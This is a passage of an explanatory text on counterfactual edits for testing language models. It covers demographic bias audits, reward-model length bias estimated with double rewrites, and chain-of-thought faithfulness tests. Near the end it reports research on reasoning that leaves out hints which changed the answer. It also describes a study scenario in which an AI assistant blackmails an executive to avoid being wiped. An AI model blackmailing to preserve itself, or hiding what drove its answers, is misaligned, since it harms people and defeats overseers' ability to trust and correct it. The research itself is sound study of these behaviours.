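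The positive control is very easy to pass, since the edit reverses the correct answer. Passing it shows that the method can detect a large effect, but not that it would detect a gender effect of one or two percentage points. The simulations are more informative about small effects, but they model the targeted edit as random noise that pushes some answers up and others down, whereas bias would often push them all in the same direction.

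### Consistent shifts

JSD measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a test that uses it can miss a consistent bias. Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% chance of treatment. Changing the patient to a woman always lowers the log-odds of treatment, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5. Paraphrasing lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in half the cases and raises them by 0.5 in the other half.

| | Chance of treatment after the edit | Average chance | Average JSD |
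|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 38% in every case | 38% | 0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 38% in half the cases, 62% in the rest | 50% | 0.011 |

Every $D_i$ is zero, so the paired test detects nothing. But women lose 12 percentage points, while the paraphrases have no average effect. If a hospital used this model, random changes from rewording would partly cancel out over many patients, but the loss for women would not.

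Yang and colleagues use regression to look for such shifts. Let $y$ be the log-odds that the model gives to one of two answers, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the swap changes text $i$ from male to female and −1 if it changes it from female to male. Then

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \Delta_i = y_{\text{swapped},\,i} - y_{\text{baseline},\,i}$$

With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, the estimate is half the difference between the two averages:

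$$\hat{\beta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{\Delta}_{\text{to female}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{to male}}\big)$$

If paraphrasing shifts $y$ by the same average amount for male and female texts, that shift appears in both averages and cancels, leaving only the part of the effect that depends on the direction of the swap.

They tested this on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The model had to choose the person's profession, and $y$ was the log-odds of "professor". For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, $\hat{\beta}$ was −0.485, so making the subject female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.62. The result was highly significant and similar for a smaller Qwen model. It also held when the comparison was with an irrelevant sentence.

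The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The model was nearly certain about most biographies, with log-odds that typically varied by 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. The bias would matter more for borderline cases, or if someone used the probabilities to rank people. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but JSD still clearly showed an effect.

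### Loans, visas and job offers

DiscrimEval also measures the direction of the change. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer someone a job, in which "yes" always benefits the person. They changed the stated age, race and gender and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

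Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two Llama models and compared 14 changes of age, race or gender with matched paraphrases. The raw scores resembled Claude's. With the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds by 1.00, and making the person 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. Yet none of the 14 comparisons was significant on any of the five measures. Yang and colleagues stress that they tested different models and that their finding doesn't contradict the original result.

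The re-analysis also measures something different from Tamkin and colleagues' score, which is a signed average. All five of its measures ignore whether the change helps or harms the person. If the word "Black" raised the log-odds by about 1 in most scenarios and paraphrases moved them by about 1 in either direction, the re-analysis would find no difference. Yang and colleagues say that their regression applies less directly here because every contrast starts from the same reference person. But they could still have compared the average shift after a change of race with the average shift after a paraphrase. Until someone does, the 0 of 14 result shows that the changes weren't detectably larger than those from rewording, but it doesn't rule out a consistent direction.

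Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on wording. They had a language model rewrite the scenarios in several styles, including a first-person account, a list of pros and cons and an emotional appeal, and the pattern of discrimination held. This is one of the remedies from epidemiology, where researchers vary the version of the treatment to see whether the effect is stable. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one particular phrasing. But the check doesn't show what the model is reacting to in the word "Black" or "white", since every rewrite contained the same labels.

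### Race and pain treatment

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) wrote 50 short cases in which a patient should receive pain medication. They gave the patient in each case eight combinations of race and gender and measured the probability that a model would refuse treatment. GPT-3's average probability of refusal was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men. This difference of 1.8 percentage points is statistically significant but small, and the study's "7% more likely" is the relative difference. The probability of refusal never reached 50%, so GPT-3 would have recommended treatment in every case and the flip rate would have been zero.

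Turning Bradley, a white man, into Latonya, a Black woman, changes the name, the words for race and gender, and the pronouns all at once. Logé and colleagues suggested that later work could add a neutral baseline for comparison, either by leaving out race and gender or by using an unrelated description such as "green" or "short".

Yang and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-2 Large, one of the models originally tested. Of the 28 comparisons between groups, 5 were significant after correction, and 3 of these showed Asian men at a disadvantage, as in the original study. But paraphrasing also changed the probability of refusal significantly in 18 of 28 tests, including 4 of the 5 where the group difference was significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on whether race specifically caused the differences. That goes a little too far, because finding both effects significant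 doesn't show that they are equal or have the same cause. GPT-2's probability of refusal depends on wording, but it may also depend on race.

A regression directly compares the two effects for male patients. The table shows the results for GPT-2. A negative number means the model was less likely to treat the non-white patient than the white patient in the baseline text. The p-values come from one-sided tests for this disadvantage.

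| Baseline | Black patient | Asian patient |
|---|---|---|
| Matched paraphrase | +0.117 (p = 0.999) | −0.004 (p = 0.427) |
| Irrelevant sentence | +0.034 (p = 0.819) | −0.087 (p < 0.001) |

Yang and colleagues count only the last of these as significant. But a one-sided p-value of 0.999 corresponds to about 0.001 for the opposite hypothesis, that GPT-2's answers more strongly favored treating the Black patient.

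The apparent favouritism could come from the choice of baseline. Unlike in the biographies, race changes here only from white to non-white, so any average shift from the paraphrase stays in the estimate. Both columns fall by 0.083 when the baseline changes from the paraphrase to the irrelevant sentence, a change that has nothing to do with the patient's race. The gap between the columns is unaffected, at 0.121 in both rows, with the Asian patient at a disadvantage compared with the Black patient. The disadvantage for Asian men in GPT-2's results therefore doesn't look like an effect of the baseline, though it could still come from their names.

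GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models show less sign of the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models, and neither put Black or Asian patients at a significant disadvantage. They also cite *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024), which found no significant overall bias on Q-Pain in eight more recent models. The sample case in that study calls the person "Patient D", so the edit changes race, gender and pronouns but not the name.

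### Names as signals of race

Researchers often change only a name to alter the apparent race or gender, because people infer both from names and real documents don't always state them. But names also differ in how many tokens they take up, which An and Rudinger (2023) examined in *Nichelle and Nancy*. The tokenizer of BERT, the classifier from earlier experiments, keeps common names such as "Nancy" whole and splits many rarer ones. In a list of 5,748 American first names, white and male names were the most likely to be a single token. Replacing a typical white name with a typical Black one therefore often changes the number of tokens as well as the apparent race.

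To separate the effects of demographics from those of token count, An and Rudinger grouped 686 names by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, with up to 30 names per group. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name shouldn't affect the answer, and recorded which wrong answers BERT chose. With the name "Nichelle", for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing the word "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Each name had a profile of hundreds of these rates, one for each word.

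They then tested whether a simple rule could tell from a name's profile which of two groups it belonged to. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. When they fixed gender and the number of tokens and varied race, the rule was nearly always right, and it separated single-token Black and white women's names perfectly. It was also nearly always right when they fixed race and gender and varied the number of tokens, so both race and token count affect how the model treats a name. In one exception, the rule couldn't tell single-token Asian men's names from single-token Asian women's names.

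An and Rudinger tested significance by shuffling the names between the two groups 10,000 times and checking whether random groups were as easy to tell apart. This compares name changes with other name changes, which are a closer match than paraphrases. An audit of medical advice could similarly replace "Nancy" with another white woman's name that is one token long, and use the resulting changes as the baseline for a swap to a Black woman's name.

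Names still differ in frequency, which An and Rudinger did not hold fixed within their groups, and a name can also suggest a person's age or social class. Telling the groups apart doesn't show how large the difference in treatment is or which group is worse off. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which split names into tokens differently. Both split "Nancy" into two tokens, so a list of names matched for one model may not be matched for another.

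### Templates that state a person's race

Inserting an explicit label into a fixed sentence avoids most of these problems. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled the gap in sentences such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" with a word for one of six racial groups. Language models then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, the researchers calculated how often the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative, and subtracted the average rate across groups.

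On one of the three sets of templates, most models called neutral sentences negative significantly more often than average when the sentences used the label "White". Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar but smaller effect. On the occupation templates, many models called neutral sentences about white people negative about as often as average, but all the models called them positive less often than average.

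Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people and suggest that the cause is markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that a president or chief executive is Black, but seldom that one is white. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and the models may be reacting to that. If so, adding the label is a compound edit that changes both the person's race and how typical the sentence is.

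The explanation is plausible but untested. Similar irregularities for gender and sexuality support it, but a direct test would require training a model on text that labels every group equally often. The phrase "White cartoonist" may also appear mostly in arguments about race, which would give it negative associations unrelated to its rarity. The effect may also be fading. In a 2024 version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, the average spread between the highest and lowest groups for this kind of error was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B.

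Changing the rest of the sentence is another useful check. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded existing templates by hand, preserving their meaning, to see whether the bias scores depended on the choice of template. Even when the labels are carefully matched, a score from one fixed set of sentences is an average over only the versions its designers wrote.

Markedness could also affect DiscrimEval, because its reference person is explicitly white. If the word "white" lowers a model's scores, every other race will seem to receive favourable treatment. Claude 2.0 favoured all four other groups, and the effect was much smaller when Tamkin and colleagues signalled race through names. The same pattern would arise if the model really favoured minority applicants but names were only a weak signal of race. Kohankhaki and colleagues propose comparing labelled and unlabelled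 text, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO". For DiscrimEval, this would mean adding scenarios that don't mention race. If adding "white" lowered the scores while adding the other racial labels left them unchanged, the apparent favouritism would come from the reference category.

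## Reward models tested with imperfect rewrites

Replacing "white" with "Black" can leave the rest of a sentence unchanged, but helpfulness and tone depend on the whole text, so changing them usually requires a rewrite. Language models can easily produce thousands of rewrites, but they rarely change only what the instructions ask for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the effect of a target factor from these imperfect rewrites and used it to study reward models.

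A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train chat models, so a chat model can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A common worry is length bias, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes as giving high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are. The paper also lists a bias towards exclamation marks, as in "Sure!"

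### Three estimates of one effect

Let $R(y)$ be the score of response $y$, leaving out the prompt for brevity, and let $W$ be 1 if the response has the target factor and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest estimate compares averages over existing responses:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i = 1} R(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i = 0} R(y_i)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of responses with and without the factor. As with the calm and excitable writers' noodle reviews, any other difference between the two groups, such as the number of typos, also affects this estimate.

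Reber and colleagues want the causal effect instead. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of a response that differ only in the target factor. The average effect among responses that have the factor (ATT) and among those that lack it (ATU) are

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big]$$

The average effect over all responses (ATE) weights these two effects by how common each kind of response is. The two effects can differ. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful might lower the reward more than making an unhelpful answer helpful would raise it.

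Only one version of each response exists, so a language model has to write the other. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the target factor to $w$. A researcher can compare the original with its rewrite, or compare the rewrite with a further rewrite of it that changes the factor back. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) makes the second comparison.

| | Original has the factor | Original lacks the factor |
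|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ |
| Two rewrites | $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives it, which it should not. They scrambled the letters in 30% of the words in reviews starting with a vowel, so that one began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o, asked to make the review start with a consonant, dropped the "It" but also corrected every typo, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the typos remained corrected and the score stayed at −5.6.

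With one rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$. With two rewrites, it is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. The difference of $-2.0$ comes from correcting the typos in the original, not from the first letter. Using two rewrites avoids this error because both texts being compared have been corrected.

### Why the errors cancel

To show when this works in general, Reber and colleagues divide a text into the target factor $W$, properties $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic) and properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling). They then make two assumptions. One is that the rewriter draws the new $\xi$ from the same distribution whichever way it changes $W$. The other is that the reward is a sum in which $\xi$ has its own term:

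$$R = R_{W,Z}(W, Z) + R_\xi(\xi)$$

Take a response that has the factor. Let $\tilde{\xi}$ be the changeable properties after one rewrite and $\tilde{\tilde{\xi}}$ those after two. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(1, Z) + \mathbb{E}\,R_\xi(\tilde{\tilde{\xi}})\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}\,R_\xi(\tilde{\xi})\big] = R_{W,Z}(1, Z) - R_{W,Z}(0, Z)$$

The two $R_\xi$ terms cancel on average because both sets of properties come from the same distribution. This leaves the effect of the factor, which under the additive formula is the same for the original text as for the rewrites, whatever the spelling. The estimate is therefore unbiased. If the rewards are also bounded and the responses are an independent sample of size $n$, its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

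The errors have to cancel only on average, not in each text. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list the off-target changes. The rewrite of the rewrite is a baseline that has been through the same rewriter, much as Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as a baseline for gender swaps.

### When the errors do not cancel

The assumption about direction is doubtful for helpfulness. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a helpful answer and 1 point for each extra sentence. Suppose also that a rewriter adds a sentence whenever it makes an answer more helpful, but doesn't change the length when it makes one less helpful. The true effect of helpfulness is 2 points.

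| Original | Reward | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | RATE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | Unhelpful: 0 | Helpful, one sentence longer: 3 | 3 |
| Unhelpful | 0 | Helpful, one sentence longer: 3 | Unhelpful, still longer: 1 | 2 |

RATE overstates the effect for answers that were already helpful. For the others, its estimate happens to be right because the added sentence remains after the second rewrite. If the rewriter also deleted a sentence when making an answer less helpful, the estimate would be 3 for both kinds of answer.

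Whether 3 is wrong depends on the causal graph. If a response has to say more to help more, the extra sentence is a mediator and 3 is the total effect of helpfulness. Reber and colleagues define the two versions of a response as identical except for the target factor, so the effect is 2 by their definition.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, found signs that whether a rewrite adds or removes a trait matters in practice. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to add a trait to some responses and remove it from others. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then scored the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the change and preserving everything else. With simple instructions, adding a trait scored 9.38 and removing one scored 7.97 when GPT-5-mini was the judge, compared with 9.44 and 8.43 when GPT-4.1-mini was. The test covered only 50 pairs of responses, and these scores don't measure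 whether the errors raise or lower the reward. Pointing the rewriter to the relevant passage and discarding traits that didn't distinguish the two responses raised the removal scores above 9.

Even those more careful rewrites could change more than intended. One was meant to make a response to "Why can cattle fly?" answer the question before giving context. The original was muddled and mentioned cattle's "wings or the ability to fly", so inserting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start also made the response clearer, and its reward rose by 2.7 points. In another response, which already denied that cattle can fly, moving the denial to a later sentence lowered the reward by 1.3 points.

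He and colleagues compare originals with single rewrites, but they count an explanation as confirmed only if adding the trait raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. This partly protects against a rewriter that tidies every text, because tidying would raise the reward in both cases and the removal would tend to fail the test. They also object that methods like RATE can test only attributes that someone has already thought of, whereas their system generates its own.

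RATE's first assumption also requires that rewriting a rewrite introduces the same kinds of error as rewriting an original. Suppose a rewriter shortens every text by 10%, so that 100 words become 90 and then 81, and the reward model gives 0.1 points per word. The second rewrite scores 0.9 points lower than the first because it is shorter. RATE therefore understates the effect by 0.9 for texts that have the factor and overstates it by 0.9 for texts that lack it. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is still right, but the two group averages differ by 1.8 points, which someone could easily mistake for a real asymmetry in the reward model.

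Studies of repeated paraphrasing partly support the idea that most of the change comes at the start. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that similarity to the original drops at the first paraphrase and then, for most models, stays roughly level. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains of rephrasings settle into short cycles while others keep drifting, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports rapid loss of wording and meaning over many rounds. RATE needs only two rounds, but its rewriter also has to reverse an attribute each time, which the models in these studies didn't have to do.

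The additivity assumption fails if typos change how much the target factor matters. For example, a reward model might score any review full of typos −8, whatever its sentiment, and score clean reviews −6 if they are negative and −4 if they are positive. If all the originals are full of typos, sentiment has no effect on their scores, but RATE gives an effect of 2 because it compares only clean texts. That estimate is correct for the rewriter's own prose, and might even be more useful than the effect on the originals for training a chat model that never makes typos.

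*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that act as judges, splits the change in a judge's scores after a rewrite into the effect of the intended edit, accidental changes to the quality under evaluation, other side effects and noise. It bounds the effect of the errors, provided that they are small compared with the intended effect, rather than assuming that they cancel.

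### Tests with planted correlations

The review with the scrambled words came from an experiment in which Reber and colleagues varied the share of typos. As the share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, they used a small sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the length of a review should have little effect on whether it sounds positive. They selected film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly with this selection. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative while RATE's stayed the same.

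The typo test is a favourable case for RATE. GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever letter a review has to start with, so the assumption about direction holds almost by construction. The assumption is less safe for helpfulness, and nobody knows the true effect there, so Reber and colleagues could check only whether RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant as they made helpful responses more complex on average, and it did.

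An estimate can be wrong even if it stays constant as the correlation between length and helpfulness in the originals changes. When half the originals are helpful, the rewriter that adds a sentence only when making answers more helpful gives an average estimate of 2.5 at any correlation, but the true effect is 2. The test would not detect this error because it comes from the rewriter, not from the selection of texts.

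### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then tested several of the leading open reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. The developers of one of the models had tried to remove biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, they had reduced length bias less than it seemed and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

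One of the paper's examples shows how the correction works. An answer about video games began without a capital letter and scored 0.117. A longer version, with proper capitals, scored 0.155, and shortening that version again gave 0.147. The apparent benefit of length is 0.038 with one rewrite and 0.007 with two, so most of it came from the tidying. Across the eight randomly chosen examples the paper prints from this collection of answers, the average benefit of length works out at 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are far too few for a precise estimate, but the longer text scored higher in all eight with one rewrite and in only five with two.

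Some of the shrinkage from the naive estimate to RATE's could come from a smaller difference in length rather than from less confounding. Both methods treat length as a yes-or-no property. If naturally long and short answers differ by 200 words and GPT-4o adds or removes only 50, RATE will find a smaller effect even if the reward per word is the same. Dividing each estimate by its corresponding difference in word count would separate the two explanations.

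RATE's result also depends on how GPT-4o lengthens a text, since adding words always adds something else too. Reber and colleagues accept that such ambiguity is unavoidable, citing Hernán's article on whether water kills, and recommend refining the instructions until the rewrites look right. An average over the ways GPT-4o lengthens texts may be the wrong quantity for training. During training, a chat model can produce longer answers in many ways and will learn the ones that score best, so a reward model with almost no average length bias could still lead it to pad its answers in a particular way.

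A rewriter can also fail because the original has no clear value of the target factor. When Reber and colleagues twice reversed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result was a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". In another example, a response was labelled negative in the data although it called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and scored 0.102, about the same as the original's 0.100. The rewrite back to negative called it "disappointing" and scored 0.051. Sentiment seems to hardly matter when the original is compared with the first rewrite, and to matter a lot when the two rewrites are compared, but only because the original was never negative.

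*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used double rewriting to test for five biases and found that length bias persisted. Reward models and language models acting as judges preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The study also had people judge the same pairs, and the models often disagreed with the majority. This comparison addresses whether a preference is a fault, which RATE leaves open, because an effect of length on reward is a bias only if the longer answers aren't better.

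The study's example of added length changes more than length. A plain sentence about exercise improving "cardiovascular health" became one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification", with a new recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day. The edit adds new information as well as jargon, which is another of the five biases in the study. A second rewrite removes the effect of the rewriter's general habits, but it can't separate length from jargon if the rewriter adds jargon whenever it lengthens a text and removes it whenever it shortens one.

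Researchers still often measure length bias by comparing existing responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.44. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against the length of solutions to maths problems and finds that several reward models give longer solutions lower scores. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so difficulty could confound this result.

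### Adjusting for off-target changes

A researcher can also measure the off-target changes and adjust for them statistically instead of trying to cancel them. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for experiments on how readers react to text. They generate texts by strengthening a feature inside a language model, such as one related to civility in comments at council meetings. This also changes other properties of the text, so they want to compare texts that differ only in the target feature.

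Adjustment requires a numerical description of each text, and the obvious choice is an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents it. It also requires overlap. If $T$ is 1 for texts with the target feature and $X$ is the description, then for every value of $X$

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid X) < 1$$

so that texts with the same description occur both with and without the feature. A complete description of a text breaks this rule because it includes the feature, as when the description of a noodle review records the words "truly great". In Feldman and colleagues' data, ordinary embeddings predicted $T$ almost perfectly.

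Near failures of overlap are also harmful. Lin and colleagues weight each text by the inverse of its probability of belonging to its group, so that unusual texts stand in for the missing ones. If a certain kind of text lacks the feature only once in 1,000 cases, that one text gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the estimate. A cruder description avoids such weights but leaves things out. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting bias by

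$$|\text{bias}| \leq \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting readers' responses, $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, and the researcher chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to express how much the omitted information might matter. A richer description tends to lower $\sigma$ and raise $\nu$. In a test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial supplied the true difference, Lin and colleagues tried many descriptions. Every estimate had a confidence interval wide enough to include both the true effect and zero.

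Feldman and colleagues address this by removing the information about $T$ from the embedding before adjusting. They either predict each number in the embedding from $T$ and keep the remainder, or drop the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They prove that the bias is then at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ limits how much the two groups still differ in off-target properties among texts with the same adjusted description, and $L$ is the most that the outcome can change per unit of that difference. In simulations based on 607,500 generated texts, with a true average effect of 5, this sharply reduced the bias compared with using full embeddings.

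However, removing everything that $T$ predicts also removes the off-target changes that accompany $T$. Suppose reviews with one unit of praise have zero or one exclamation marks, reviews with two units have one or two, and the score is still $3P + 2E$.

| Praise | Exclamation marks | Score | Marks minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | −0.5 |
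| 2 | 2 | 10 | +0.5 |

Comparing the two reviews with one exclamation mark gives $8 - 5 = 3$, the correct effect of praise. Comparing reviews with the same value in the last column gives $8 - 3 = 5$ or $10 - 5 = 5$, the same as without any adjustment. With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the bound still holds, but it allows a bias of up to 4. The simulations could not reveal this problem because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the embeddings left after the removal, so the off-target differences it had erased did not affect them.

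Counting the exclamation marks works in this example because both groups include some reviews with exactly one. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a rewriter lengthens answers when making them more helpful could compare helpful and unhelpful rewrites with the same word count, if there are enough of them. This method corrects only for changes that someone has thought to measure. Double rewriting can also remove unnoticed changes, provided that the rewriter makes them in both directions.

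## Edits to a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. To test whether a sentence affects the answer, researchers edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In a causal graph, the reasoning is a mediator between the prompt and the answer, and the edit sets its value from outside.

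### Shortened and corrupted reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model in four ways. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest again. They also replaced the reasoning with dots, and paraphrased its opening sentences before the model continued.

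In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The table shows how often the model's answer after an edit differed from its answer after the full reasoning, averaged over the points where the researchers made the edit.

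| Task | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Replacing the model's written reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy above answering without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly lowered accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

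The low figures for science are harder to interpret because a model that gets 96% of the questions right without reasoning will usually give the same answer with it, even if the written explanation is accurate. Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, compared answers with and without reasoning in three other model families. After they corrected for the models' preferences for certain answer options, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$).

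Removing single steps has a similar problem. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a score that averages the change in the answer's probability over all $T$ steps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\big|$$

A higher score is meant to indicate more faithful reasoning, but among correct answers, reasoning that human annotators had judged faithful averaged 0.230, while reasoning they had judged an after-the-fact justification averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again. The score and the labels can't both be good measures of faithfulness, and the labels may also be wrong, because the annotators couldn't see the model's computation either.

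The reasoning about Mark's trees might contain the step "12 + 13 = 25". If an experimenter deletes it, the model may redo the sum and still answer 25, so the step appears unnecessary. If the experimenter instead changes 25 to 26, the same model may copy the 26, which suggests that the step determines the answer. The model may also correct the error, so its answer stays the same even though it would have relied on the original step.

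### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) edited the prompt instead. They added a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. The models often did not mention it. This test shows when an explanation omits an influence on the answer, but it does not show whether the reasoning contributed to the switch.

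Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small open models and found that at least 80% of the switches came without a mention. They then separated two causal paths. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer:

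$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for every model and task. The hint could therefore influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. But much of this effect might come from the last sentence of the reasoning, if that sentence names the hinted answer and the model simply repeats it.

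Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because models often mention the hint if they get enough attempts. For one model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 0.9. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs would have about the same chance, $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, yet someone who reads a single run would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

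### Continuing from a chosen sentence

Resampling measures the effect of a sentence without anyone having to write a replacement. The experimenter keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the outcomes with those of continuations that start just after the sentence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the sentence's advantage. For a sentence $a$ that follows the text $s$,

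$$A(s, a) = P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a) - P(\text{outcome} \mid s)$$

On one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that only read the reasoning were poor at identifying the sentences that mattered, especially when the final answer was correct.

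*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study why models choose blackmail. In its scenario, adapted from Lynch and colleagues (2025), a company plans to wipe an AI assistant called Alex. Alex can read the company's emails, which reveal that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence in those runs. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

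Their basic measure is the KL divergence between the outcomes when the model writes something different in place of sentence $S_i$ and the outcomes when $S_i$ stays:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \text{KL}\big(P(\text{outcome} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, P(\text{outcome} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\big)$$

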